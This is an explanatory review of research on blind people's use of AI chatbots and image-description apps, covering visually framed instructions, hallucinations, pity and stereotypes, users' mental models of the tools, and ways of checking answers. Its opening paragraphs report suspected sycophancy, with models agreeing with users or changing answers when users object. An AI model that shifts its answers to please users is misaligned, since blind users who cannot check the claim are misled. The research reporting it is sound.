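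Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think that GPT-4o sometimes guessed what people wanted to hear, but they didn't test this, and their results don't clearly show it. The app gave fully correct answers to 68% of questions that asked it to confirm something, well above the rate for reading text. In the cheese exchange, the user raised the possibility of mold and the model answered that there was none. To measure sycophancy, the researchers would have had to ask about the same photo with and without a hint of the answer the user wanted.

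Arguing with the app has the same weakness. One man asked how a blind person could change the black ink cartridge in his printer, and the instructions mentioned markings that didn't exist. "It tried to tell me there were braille labels on the ink cartridges," he said. He challenged the claim, which a person can check by touch. When users can't check a claim that way, and they object and hear a different answer, they can't tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or changed its answer only because they objected. According to research cited in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), language models become more likely to change their answers for this reason as a user keeps objecting.

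## Answers written for sighted people

An answer can be true and still be no use to a blind person. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, watched blind people photograph a lamp timer and ask AI apps questions such as "Is this the manual override switch?" Often the app just described the picture, with replies like "The image shows a person holding a timer." A test that looked only for false statements would find nothing wrong with that. Other answers are correct for someone who can see the screen or the object, but leave out what a blind person needs. (One video test, which the section on testing covers, does check whether models adapt to a blind user.)

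### "Click the green button"

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who solved computer problems with both chatbots and accessibility forums, where screen reader users help each other. In one example, a user told ChatGPT they were blind and asked for instructions for sharing a document in Excel that would work with a screen reader. The answer included "click the green button". The button may well have been green, but a screen reader announces a button's name, not its colour.

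Participants also got answers with phrases like "click here" and "navigate to that". One man's reaction was "here where? that what?" A sighted reader can look at the screen to see what these words refer to, but a blind reader has to search the menus by ear or ask again.

Some instructions were for the wrong system. One man asked about JAWS, a Windows screen reader, and got an answer that mixed in steps for Apple's VoiceOver, apparently because he had asked about his iPhone in an earlier chat. He went through the menus repeatedly before he realised the mistake. Six participants had noticed this kind of mixing. Another participant got Mac instructions whenever she forgot to mention Windows.

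Chatbots also gave stock advice such as resetting a program to its defaults. A reset is usually a nuisance for a sighted user, but it may erase the settings that make the computer usable for a blind user. One man refused to try it because restoring his setup would be "a whole project".

Five participants asked for step-by-step instructions but got paragraphs with several actions in one sentence. By the time they finished the first action, they had forgotten the others and had to listen again.

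People on the forums often give exact keystrokes or menu paths, because they use the same software in the same way as participants. Participants usually tried forums first, but a thread of 20 posts took them 25 to 30 minutes to hear, and ten of them said the solution was often scattered across several posts. One man heard what sounded like the fix for a JAWS error, then learned from the next reply that it worked only on older versions. Participants therefore switched between chatbots, which gave quick answers that needed a lot of checking, and forums, where the advice suited them but took a long time to find.

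Kodandaram and colleagues relied on what people remembered and demonstrated, so the study can't show how often chatbots give visual instructions. In describing the interviews, they name ChatGPT and Gemini but not the versions, and newer models may do better.

### Assembling and operating products

Manuals for physical products rely heavily on drawings, and AI apps often fail to describe them usefully. Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed 15 blind people about this problem. One was learning to use a thermostat whose manual apparently had arrows showing which way to turn the dial for more heat. Be My AI's description was "turn the knob", with no indication of which way or how far. Interviewees estimated that they finished such tasks without human help only about 10% of the time.

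In June and July 2025, the researchers watched seven other blind people try four tasks with the manufacturers' manuals and AI apps. Most used Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. The time limits were about four times as long as six sighted members of the research team had needed.

| Task | Sighted average | Time limit | Finished without help | Steps correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
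| Desk organizer (first two steps) | 9 min | 32 min | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Ring light | 3 min | 12 min | 1 of 7 | 48% |
| Lamp timer | 6 min | 24 min | 0 of 7 | 11% setting it, 0% finding a fault |
| Alarm clock | 4 min | 16 min | 0 of 7 | 0% setting it, 0% finding a fault |

Only one of the 28 attempts succeeded, when a former carpenter assembled the ring light in 10 minutes. (The paper's introduction gives the number of successes as zero, but its results include this one.) Every step after a mistake counted as wrong, so people probably did more right than the percentages show.

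The ring light's manual was already close to what a blind reader needs. Each step had one action, and the parts were easy to tell apart by touch. The carpenter got three of the four organizer actions right, while two people who called themselves experts with the apps got none. In this small group, experience with the materials seems to have helped more than skill at writing requests.

Even after participants asked for non-visual answers, about 80% of responses still relied on colours, part letters or figures. One woman told ChatGPT that she was blind and asked how to set the timer to 7 p.m. without any mention of colours. The answer began, "On the dark side of the dial you will find 7PM marked." This was accurate, since the dark side stood for the evening hours, but the dial's markings were purely visual, so describing where they were could not help her. She needed another method, perhaps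 counting the timer's pins by touch, or to be told that this step required sight.

The researchers also found hallucinations in 64% of all responses, including controls that didn't exist and a click that never happened. Be My AI identified part B of the organizer as a wooden panel in one session and a screw in another, but it was a mesh panel. An interviewee who had searched a device for a nonexistent button said that "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions."

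### One instruction, rewritten

The organizer's manual begins "Insert panels D into A". A sighted reader finds D and A in the drawing and sees how they fit together. When participants asked for help, the researchers explained the step in terms of touch. A written version based on their explanation could go like this:

1. Find the two large wooden boards. Each has a handle hole near one end, grooves on one face and a smooth face on the other side.
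2. Stand one board on your left and one on your right, with the handle holes at the top and the grooves facing each other.
3. Among the mesh panels, find the two plain rectangular ones with no round bumps.
4. Slide the short edges of one plain panel into the grooves, at the same height on both boards.
5. Run your hand across the panel. It should be level. If it slopes, pull it out and move one end to the matching groove.
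6. Do the same with the second plain panel. Each groove holds only one.

The original leaves out how the parts feel, which way round they go, how to tell whether the step has worked and what to do if it hasn't. The drawing supplies most of this for a sighted reader. Blind interviewees had asked for these details. One wanted to know first how to hold an object, because "Then 'left' and 'right' finally mean something."

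With this kind of help, given one step at a time, participants needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than with the AI apps. The result shows that this wording works, but the researchers knew the products and could see the table, so it doesn't show that an app can produce the same wording.

### Furniture instructions from a newer model

*AssemblyLens* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that comes closer to writing for blind readers. It gives a furniture manual to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists the parts, works out where each one goes and writes the instructions. The prompt bans part letters and comparisons that depend on sight. The instructions start with an overview of the finished piece, in under 300 words, and then give the steps. A person checks the model's work at every stage.

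The team tried the system on 34 manuals. A person had to correct Gemini's list of parts for two manuals, its placement of parts for four and its text for three. Liu and colleagues didn't record whether these were the same manuals, so the number needing any correction could be anywhere from four to nine. One text forbade power drills, though the manual didn't, and another left out that a nut had to be tightened from both sides.

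Eight blind people then used the checked instructions to build a shoe rack and an office chair. Three hadn't tried to assemble furniture in the previous two years, and two had tried and failed. All eight finished both pieces, taking about 20 minutes on average for the rack and 17 for the chair.

A researcher stayed in the room, and four people got minor help, such as finding a dropped part. One woman needed someone to hold the chair's seat and back in line. Another got stuck for ten minutes on each piece and needed guidance. Some of the finished furniture still had mistakes. The paper counts these together with mistakes that people corrected, so it's unclear how many pieces were ready to use.

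One man assembling a shoe rack skipped the overview. He caught the words "shelf" and "long tubes" and joined all the long tubes into one long shelf, then went back to the beginning and learned what he was building. People who listened to the overview first hesitated less, but nobody tested the same steps without it, so we don't know how much it helped.

Even accurate text left out details that participants found by touch. The rack's fabric shelves had a right side and a wrong side. The manual didn't mention this, so the instructions didn't either, and four people put fabric on upside down. The plastic connectors had spare holes, and two people spent a long time working out what the holes were for. The text also told people to line up the chair's seat and back on a flat surface, as the drawings showed. Four people instead rested the parts on their legs, where they could feel a part slip.

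The outcome looks far better than the one from 2025, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer model, because people had corrected its text, the furniture was different and a researcher could step in. Liu and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested how blind people would manage alone with unchecked instructions.

### Pity and stereotypes

Answers to questions about blindness can be insulting as well as useless. Three people Adnin and Das interviewed in early 2024 had asked ChatGPT or Copilot for information related to blindness and received condolences, along the lines of "I'm sorry, you're blind." One, Bella, responded, "Seriously, can we move on?" A screen reader user may have to hear such a sentence before getting to the information, while a sighted reader can skip it.

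During the interviews, Noah and Gina asked ChatGPT for stories about a blind person travelling to a new country, and it described the traveller as "courageous" and "resilient". Noah didn't consider this a "major deal breaker", but he could imagine his blind friends objecting that "we're not all courageous". Such praise implies that an ordinary trip is a feat for a blind person. Adnin and Das link it to "inspiration porn", a critical term for portrayals that use disabled people to inspire everyone else.

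Daisy asked ChatGPT for a story about a disabled person going on an adventure. It wrote about a family of adventurers whose disabled member stayed home, which was insulting and not what she had asked for.

Stereotypes can also lead to false descriptions. In the stock photo of a man walking a dog, Be My AI called the animal a guide dog although it wore no harness. When a participant challenged this, the app replied that it had assumed so because the man had a white cane.

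Some users wrote back to correct the chatbot, which has to do with how they thought it learned.

### Is the training data to blame?

Some of Adnin and Das's interviewees blamed the text that models learn from. Kevin thought it was "probably mostly [nondisabled] people writing about us". This explanation is plausible, but Adnin and Das didn't test it.

There is better evidence that most of the instructions a model can learn from were made for sighted people. Kodandaram and colleagues point to Microsoft's own guide to inserting a table in Word, which relies on annotated screenshots and gives no equivalent keyboard shortcuts. Of the 34 furniture manuals that Liu and colleagues collected, only two had any written instructions. Sighted people also give spoken instructions that only make sense to someone who can see. One of Padma Reddy and colleagues' interviewees recalled a Be My Eyes volunteer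 who kept saying "press that one...no, the other one".

The photo test by Garg and colleagues offers a little support for this in the case of images. GPT-4.1 did worse on sideways photos, as one would expect if it had learned mostly from upright ones.

Training data probably isn't the whole explanation. In the organizer task, ChatGPT once described a part by its oval handle hole, which a blind person can feel. So the models could write non-visual descriptions in 2025 but didn't do it reliably, which suggests that further training or better instructions from the app could make them more consistent. The condolences may also arise because developers train chatbots to sound sympathetic, and a model might respond to blindness as if it were bad news. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different text, which researchers would need to do to separate these causes.

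### Measuring ableism in models

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, including pity and stereotypes. According to *AccessEval* (2025), earlier tests of language models mostly looked for openly ableist language. The paper introduces a benchmark for subtler bias, such as avoiding a question or answering too cautiously. *ABLEIST* (2025) examines hiring scenarios that language models wrote and distinguishes several kinds of ableism, including "one-size-fits-all ableism" and "technoableism".

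Subtle bias is hard to measure automatically. For *ABLEIST*, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label bias in the model-written scenarios, and compared its labels with people's on 100 examples. The labelling model was accurate 88% of the time for "ability saviorism" but only 73% for "anticipated ableism". Because about a quarter of the "anticipated ableism" labels were wrong, a small difference between two models on that measure would mean little.

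Both benchmarks date from autumn 2025, so they don't show whether the models of late 2026 respond with less pity or fewer stereotypes. Hiring scenarios are also very different from a blind person asking for help with Excel. A more relevant test would send a model the same request with and without the words "I am blind". When those words are included, the answer should use button names and keystrokes instead of colours, and it shouldn't begin with an apology.

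## How blind users think the tools work

When a chatbot told Carla, a clinical psychologist, that it was sorry she was blind, she replied that it shouldn't say that to blind people. She hoped her correction "would be incorporated in the future", which assumes that chatbots can learn from users' corrections. Researchers call a user's idea of how a system works a mental model. It guides what users ask of the system and when they believe it.

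### How the interviews worked

Carla was one of 19 blind people Adnin and Das interviewed over Zoom between January and March 2024. They selected people who had used generative AI in the previous four months. Most were intermediate users, and 11 had some programming experience. Eleven used ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web.

In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, participants shared their screens, showed old chats and typed new requests. For Be My AI, they held their phones near the computer so the researchers could hear the descriptions. Everyone received the same two photos in advance, one of a man walking a dog and one of two people shopping for clothes. This let the researchers compare each description with a picture they knew.

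Adnin and Das then asked participants how the tools worked, including whether they understood questions and where their answers came from. They questioned participants most closely about wrong or surprising answers, because people tend to reveal what they expected when something else happens. To avoid planting ideas, they didn't use terms like "training data" or even "generative AI" unless the participant did so first, and they didn't answer questions about how AI works. Similar studies have asked people to draw diagrams, but Adnin and Das left this out to keep the interviews accessible.

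The research describes seven ideas about how the tools work but doesn't report how many people held each one. The ideas overlap. For example, Adam, an accessibility designer, described ChatGPT as a word machine, a partner and just a computer.

### Search engine, database or word machine

Most participants thought chatbots searched the web. Ethan called ChatGPT "Google search on steroids", and many people used it instead of Google because it gave them an answer without a list of links to work through. When a chatbot made an error, some assumed it had found an outdated or unreliable page.

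In early 2024, Copilot and ChatGPT 4 could search the web, but ChatGPT 3.5 could not. Ruby, who used ChatGPT 3.5, asked about a weight loss programme and guessed that the answer came from a medical or nutrition website because it included advice to consult her doctor. More likely, the model included that advice because it is common in the weight loss texts it was trained on.

The idea is closer to the truth now that many chatbots search the web. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) reports that supplying GPT-4 with search results improved its accuracy on a set of factual questions by 32.6% to 49.0%. But chatbots don't search for every question, and when they do, a language model still writes the answer and can misreport a page's content.

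People who think of a chatbot as a search engine may trust it too much when it names its sources. Portia said that in such cases "I don't have to fact check". Adnin and Das cite research from 2024 or earlier showing that the sources chatbots named often didn't support their claims. Current tools may do better, but users still have to open a source to know whether it supports a claim.

Other participants imagined a huge database. Portia reasoned that "the information has to sit somewhere". Sara called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and thought that if it had no answer, she wouldn't find one anywhere. Ethan and Bella knew the term "large language model" but took it to mean a store of data that the software searches by keyword.

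This is partly right. A model's answers draw on an enormous amount of text, and it can sometimes reproduce famous passages word for word. Some products also connect the model to collections of documents. But the model itself has no records to look up. Lin describes what it retains as a "lossy" compression of its training text, meaning that much of the detail is gone. Unlike a database search, which returns nothing when it finds no match, a language model can produce a fluent answer about something it has barely any information on.

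In *From Practice to Perception*, a set of slides about the study, Das calls the database idea flawed and says it makes people trust chatbots too much. The idea also led participants to trust chatbots with the wrong questions. Several thought chatbots were best at factual questions, but asking a chatbot without web access for an obscure fact was one of the riskiest ways to use it. Someone who shares Sara's view might also give up looking for information that exists.

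Mike, Kevin, Julia and Adam had the most accurate idea of how the tools work. Adam called ChatGPT a "word generating machine", and Kevin said it came up with words that string together and "sound vaguely intelligent". This fits how a model builds an answer one token at a time. All four either had programmed or had a partner who worked in technology.

Even the idea that a model predicts the next word can mislead people who treat it as a full explanation. Adam concluded that ChatGPT could only "regurgitate very common themes" and would never invent a new plot. Lin argues that a model produces text by predicting the next word, but that this doesn't limit what a system built around the model can do. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses a language model to propose solutions to mathematical problems and tests each one automatically. On 67 problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and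 improved on several.

### Siri, a secretary and a computer

Participants also compared the new tools with ones they already knew. Ivan described generative AI as "more in-depth AI" than voice assistants such as Siri or apps such as Seeing AI, and several people doubted that the older tools counted as AI. The new tools did give fuller answers and were easier to talk to. But experience with the older tools did little to prepare participants for the new ones' errors, which are harder to notice. Even the participants who were more sceptical of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were so detailed.

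Others compared chatbots to people. Gina described hers as the notetaker and secretary "you never had", Frank thought of a librarian, and Julia thought of a best friend and mentor who was never in a bad mood. These comparisons describe the experience well, since a chatbot will answer the same question many times without getting impatient, but they are a poorer guide to reliability. Adam compared using ChatGPT to getting to know a work partner until you learn "what you can trust and what you can't". That works with a colleague because their abilities change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

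Henry noticed that ChatGPT, like a person, had good days and bad days, and he couldn't imagine why. One likely reason is that the software chooses each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a better answer one day than the next.

Adnin and Das suggest that thinking of a chatbot as a friend may have made participants trust it more, but say this needs more research. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) is about a related effect, but believing a chatbot has a mind isn't the same as believing its answers. Comparisons with people can also express doubt that a tool is accurate, as in the phrase "overenthusiastic drunk acquaintance" in the title of Cha and colleagues' study of software professionals.

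On reflection, Ethan, Adam, Daisy and Mike agreed that a chatbot is "just a computer" and will never be as good as a human. They had seen chatbots fail at anagrams, logic problems and complicated code. Anagrams are hard partly because models process text as tokens, without direct access to the letters. The four were right not to expect human judgment, but their list of weaknesses is out of date. Current models are far better at mathematics and programming. Someone who stopped giving chatbots these tasks in 2024 may not know this.

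### Whether the tool learns from what people type

Some participants believed chatbots stored everyone's prompts and reused them. Sara thought that if she asked for an email, ChatGPT might draw on a similar one that somebody else had requested.

Lin separates three kinds of memory that people often confuse. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. The model receives the current conversation again with each new message, up to a length limit. Outside the model, the product may save past chats or a profile of the user and add parts of them to later conversations. Companies may also train future models on saved chats. Sara was right that a company might store and reuse her words, but wrong to picture ChatGPT searching through other people's emails as it wrote hers.

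Carla's correction could have improved the rest of that conversation. If the product saves information about its users, the correction might also affect her later conversations. It could help other blind people only if the company trained a future model on her chat, and even then it would be one message among a vast number.

Blindness may have affected how participants thought ChatGPT learns from feedback. Because ChatGPT's feedback buttons were unlabeled, many participants didn't know they could rate an answer, so they typed corrections instead. Since they could reopen old chats, they assumed that ChatGPT would use those corrections in future conversations. Adnin and Das contrast these participants with sighted users, who knew about the ratings and expected them to improve the system. The missing labels may therefore have led people to spend effort on corrections that the company might not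 read.

### How sighted users compare

Adnin and Das took their comparison from *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), which reports interviews with 19 chatbot users in July and August 2023. Participants drew diagrams of how they thought the chatbot produced answers and what it did with their messages.

| Idea | Users in the 2023 study | Closest idea among blind participants |
|---|---|---|
| Answers come from "magic" | 4 | None reported |
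| The chatbot is a "super searcher" | 8 | Google search or a huge database |
| The chatbot predicts words | 6 | Word generating machine |
| Messages show whether users are satisfied | 8 | None reported |
| Messages become training data | 10 | Stored and reused prompts |

(The first three rows are about how the chatbot writes answers, and the last two are about how it improves. The researchers placed 18 people in each group.)

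In both groups, searching was a popular explanation, and the people who described word prediction had some link to technology. In the 2023 study, all six who did so had technical backgrounds. But so did three people who thought of ChatGPT as magic or a searcher, which shows that a technical background did not guarantee an accurate idea of how it works.

Ten participants in the 2023 study thought their messages became training data, and five of those ten had no technical background. People who could presumably see the feedback buttons often believed that the system learned from their chats too. The buttons' missing labels are therefore a better explanation for why blind participants typed their corrections than for why they expected the corrections to work.

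### Blaming the photo or the prompt

When Be My AI got a description wrong, all of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected the photo, mentioning lighting, blur, glare and the distance from the camera. Some were readier to criticise their own photography than the app. Ethan similarly blamed himself for bad responses to text, saying they meant he had written "a bad prompt".

When describing a photo of a man and his dog, Be My AI kept swapping the cane and the lead. Participants hadn't taken the photo, so their camera skills couldn't have caused the error. Sara still wondered whether the picture "got turned around when it got uploaded", which hadn't happened.

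Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, found the same habit in interviews with six people and named it "Self-Blame Bias". One participant described it as "garbage in, garbage out". Sakib and colleagues argue that this protects the AI from scrutiny. Someone who blames the photo has no reason to trust the app less next time. A sighted person who sees a clear photo and a wrong description can rule out the photo, but a blind person often can't. (Neither study asked sighted people about errors in the same way, so we don't know how much more often blind people blame themselves.)

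Blaming the photo is often reasonable. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors came on flawed photos. But the researchers could identify the product in every photo, so the model also failed to use information that was there. The diary study of GPT-4o likewise found many false answers to questions that were answerable from the photo.

Taking another photo makes sense whether the photo or the tool is at fault, because a small change in the angle can produce a correct answer. But the user may draw the wrong conclusion about what caused the error. Few people in Garg and colleagues' survey were confident that they knew why a photo had failed. Sakib and colleagues expect self-blame to do more damage with AI agents, because a user who takes the blame for an early mistake may let the agent continue with the remaining steps.

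People may also blame the photo because they think of the app as an eye that just reports what is in front of it, so a wrong description suggests a bad view. Adnin and Das didn't explore how participants thought image recognition worked, but *Misfitting With AI* (2024) has some evidence from interviews with 26 blind and low-vision people in autumn 2023. One participant rejected the claim that such apps see on blind people's behalf, because the claim treats seeing as objective when it involves interpretation.

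Seeing AI told one participant to complete some paperwork by October 1st, but the document said "10/01", which meant 10 January. The app had apparently recognised the characters correctly and then misinterpreted the date, so a better photo would not have helped. The spoken sentence gave no sign that the date could be read another way.

### Judging whether media is AI-made

People also need some idea of what AI produces when they come across it online. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people about AI-generated media. Participants opened items from a set of 12 AI-made pictures, videos and audio clips on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and explained what they noticed.

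Sighted participants looked for things such as odd reflections in people's eyes, faces that moved strangely and scenes that seemed too perfect. Blind and low-vision participants relied mainly on sound, including a voice's tone, pitch and breathing. Both groups also used what they already knew, such as how a public figure normally behaves.

Sound is a weak basis for judging whether a voice is AI-generated. Ide and colleagues cite a study in which listeners identified AI speech only slightly better than chance, and synthetic voices have improved since. Blind people also hear synthetic speech all day from their screen readers, which Ide and colleagues think makes them pay more attention to what a voice says than to how it sounds. Henry, the musician in Adnin and Das's study, said he was usually good at detecting scams but didn't think he could detect a cloned voice.

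Many of the items included a notice that AI had made them. The researchers recorded which of these notices people used before anyone pointed them out.

| Where the sign was | BLV participants (13) | Sighted participants (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Description | 3 | 8 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Watermark in the picture | 0 | 8 |
| One-line AI label | 0 | 5 |
| Label hidden in the description | 1 | 1 |
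| Label that alternates with other text | 0 | 1 |

Blind and low-vision participants did about as well as sighted ones with titles and hashtags, which a screen reader can read aloud. None used watermarks, because they are part of the picture. The platforms' own labels were text, but poor page structure made them hard to reach, and looking for them meant listening to the screen reader and the video at the same time. The one blind or low-vision participant who found YouTube's hidden note thought it meant the video had been edited, not necessarily made by AI.

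The study can't show which group was better at recognising AI-made media, because every item was AI-generated and someone who called everything fake would have been right each time. Participants also knew the study was about AI, and probably paid closer attention than they would at home. The counts do show that blind people have to judge by ear when the only sign of AI is visual.

### Do better mental models lead to better decisions?

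Adnin and Das argue that wrong ideas about AI can lead to unsafe use, and they want tools to help people form better ones. They cite research in which people did better with an AI system when they had a good idea of where it made mistakes. But people can know where a tool fails without knowing how it works. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is a database but has learned never to trust it with medication doses may be safer than someone who can explain how it predicts words.

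The interviews show that users' ideas of how the tools work can be only loosely connected to how much they trust them. Adam and Kevin both thought of ChatGPT as a machine that strings words together, yet Kevin thought it was right on general points 90% of the time and Adam "99.999% of the time". Julia and Mike had the same idea of how it worked but were more sceptical. Sara called ChatGPT the king of knowledge but still doubted Be My AI's claim that the dog in a photo was a Rottweiler. Ruby, who knew that Rottweilers are seldom guide dogs, doubted it too.

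Knowing the subject also helped a participant in Dey and colleagues' study catch a wrong measurement. Adnin and Das found that people deciding whether to check an answer weighed the context, the stakes, how easy it was to check and how believable it sounded. Only the last of these depends much on how they think the tool works.

The 2023 interviews come closer to a test, because the researchers corrected people's ideas during the session. They told 16 participants that a model can memorise its training data and reveal it to others. Four became more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared. Most were unconcerned, some because they had never shared anything sensitive and so had nothing to change. The researchers didn't check what people did later.

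Better knowledge may also be hard to act on. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) found that blind users struggled both to grasp how often a recognition tool was wrong and to spot individual errors. A user who learns that a quarter of an app's answers contain mistakes can use this to decide which tasks to give the app, but not to tell which answers are wrong.

Changing how people work with the tool may help more than explaining how it works. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. Accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources. These doctors could see the screen and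 knew the subject, so the result may not apply to a blind person using AI to read a medicine label.

More recent studies describe blind users as fairly sceptical. Dey and colleagues' participants treated descriptions with what the researchers call "calibrated skepticism", and Kodandaram and colleagues cite another study in which blind people were critical of both AI tools and the information they gave. These studies had different participants and weren't designed to record how they thought the tools worked. The scepticism could come from a better understanding of AI or from encountering more errors.

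An experiment could separate the effect of understanding word prediction from the effect of knowing the app's typical mistakes. Researchers could explain word prediction to one group of blind users, show a second group examples of the mistakes, and teach a third group nothing. All three groups would then use the same app on the same photos, and the researchers would count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with blind users.

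## Checking an answer without sight

A blind user who knows that an app makes mistakes still has to decide whether to believe each answer. They can check by feeling the object, taking another photo or asking someone, but each method takes time and misses some errors. Checking every answer would take away much of the app's benefit.

### Deciding whether to check

Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people and identified four factors that affect whether they check an answer. The first is context, meaning what the answer is for. Participants were more likely to check answers about health or money, and anything they would publish or use at work, than answers for their own use. The second is the stakes, which can differ within one context. When someone is cooking, a mistake about an allergen matters more than a mistake about the seasoning. The other two are how easy the answer is to check and how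 believable it sounds.

These factors can conflict. Someone may check a plausible answer because a mistake would be serious, or accept a slightly doubtful one because no sighted person is around.

As an illustration, the four factors fit into a simple rule. Check when

p × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if they act on a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. The answer's believability affects p, the context and stakes determine L, and the ease of checking determines c. The studies' participants did not do this calculation, and the numbers below are invented.

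Suppose an app describes a shirt as blue, and a blind user thinks there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. They would give up 20 minutes to avoid wearing the wrong colour to work, so checking is worth up to two minutes of their time. Calling a volunteer and holding up the shirt takes five minutes, so they could reasonably skip the check. A sighted person facing the same risk and the same loss would check, because looking at the shirt takes two seconds.

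L is much larger for a medicine dose. If a wrong dose would mean two days in bed, L is 2,880 minutes, and a 10% chance of error makes p × L 288 minutes. A five-minute call is worth it, even if p is only 1%. But p is the user's own estimate, and a fluent, detailed answer can lower it without being more accurate. A user who believes the app misreads one dose in a thousand would get 2.9 minutes and skip the call, even if the real rate were one in ten.

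The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share d of errors, the user should compare d × p × L with c, and some risk remains after the check. People can also decide not to act on an answer, for example by waiting to take the medicine until they can ask a pharmacist.

People's accounts of their habits mostly fit the rule. Julia, the community manager in Adnin and Das's study, asks a sighted person to check Be My AI's descriptions before she publishes them as alt text, because other people will rely on them. One participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues wouldn't fully trust AI about medicine. Blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medication labels and medical reports, but were happy with a single short answer when little depended on it. Their estimates of how likely the AI was to be wrong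 varied a lot, though. One trusted the text on packages because "the app would not invent information", but vision-language models do invent text when they can't read a label.

### Touch, sound and memory

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people about the AI errors they had encountered and how they caught them. Before the interview, each participant sent examples of AI answers that they trusted, doubted or weren't sure about. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven had used Be My AI, which was still in testing, so most of the accounts concern older apps.

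Many participants checked answers against what they could feel or hear. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. An app identified another package as an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the person holding it could feel through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. Another participant could tell from the material that a shirt was the lavender one, though Seeing AI had described it as light blue.

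Memory also helped people catch errors. Seeing AI described the Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, on one participant's T-shirt as an animal, but the participant knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it. Someone else tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell.

These checks work best on familiar objects within reach. Touch can't distinguish two cans of the same size, and neither touch nor smell helps with a distant object or a picture on a screen. Memory can also mislead. Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room to a teacher, who thought this unlikely, having never come across one in a school staff room, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

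Touch can also help people judge the app itself. In another study, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, a participant noticed that one model called a bottle square and another called it rounded. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he would know which was right and would trust the other model less. But a model that gets the shape right may still misread the dose. In the diary study of GPT-4o, answers about visible qualities were far more reliable than answers about text.

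Several of Alharbi and colleagues' participants had become so used to errors in text that they corrected them without effort. They heard "dot corn" and knew it meant "dot com", or heard "Heetos" and thought of Cheetos. This works only when an error sounds wrong, which is less likely with a vision-language model, so people who learned to catch mistakes with older apps may be overconfident with newer ones.

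Omissions are even harder to catch. Seeing AI read one participant the text on forms without mentioning the checkboxes or the blank spaces to fill in. Nothing in the spoken text sounded wrong, so a listener would have noticed only if they already knew the form.

People can sometimes test an answer by acting on it when a mistake would do no harm. The teacher with the vending machine wanted to give family the extension number of a work phone for emergencies. The teacher asked Be My AI to read the number, then called it and reached the school counsellor. The call took a minute and kept the teacher from giving family the wrong number.

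### Taking another photo or asking again

A new photo helps most when the error came from a problem with the first one, such as glare or a cut-off label. Turning the object may bring the missing text into view. But small print that was too blurred to read in the first photo may be just as blurred in the second, and a user who hears two different answers may not know which to believe.

People can also change the scene and check whether the description changes with it. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of blind people's use of generative AI, a blind co-author kept records of his own use. He asked Be My AI to describe a radiator's control panel, switched the buttons on and off several times and varied his questions. This was a good test, but he needed his sighted partner to look at the panel before he learned that the app had kept giving wrong details,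 such as a green power button when the button wasn't lit. He called this a "turning point", after which he couldn't fully trust the app.

Asking the same question again takes only seconds. Carla, the psychologist, asked at different times, and Julia started a new chat. A new chat is better because an earlier mistake in an existing chat can influence the next reply.

Others checked with a second app, which sometimes didn't help. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and the other a hat. Another participant could tell that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't use Seeing AI to check because the buttons had symbols instead of words. Two apps may also run the same company's model, in which case checking one against the other adds little.

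People can check text answers against an outside source. Bella checked a JAWS command on the website of the company that makes JAWS, and one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants searched the web for unfamiliar brand names to see whether they existed. A search can show that a brand is real, but not that it's the brand on the can.

### When two answers agree

Two matching answers are reassuring, but how much they should reassure depends on whether the second answer would have repeated a mistake in the first. Suppose an app's first answer is right 78% of the time. Let r be the probability that, if the first answer is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer. For simplicity, assume that a right answer always comes out the same way twice. The two answers then agree with probability 0.78 + 0.22r, and when they agree, the chance that they are right is

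0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.22r)

| r | How often the answers agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 78% |

When r is 0.1, agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. When r is 0.8, the app seems very consistent, but agreement raises the chance of a right answer by only four percentage points. The remaining chance of an error is 18%, which makes p × L 518 minutes in the medicine example, so the user should still call someone.

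Asking the same model about the same photo probably gives a high r, because whatever caused the first error is still there. If the software always picks the most likely next word, the second answer will usually be identical to the first, and r will be close to 1. A new photo or a different company's model should lower r, though not always by much, since models learn from similar material. When Garg and colleagues tested four models on a photo of Sprite Zero that didn't show the brand, three answered Pepsi Zero, so a user who asked those three would have heard the same wrong answer each time.

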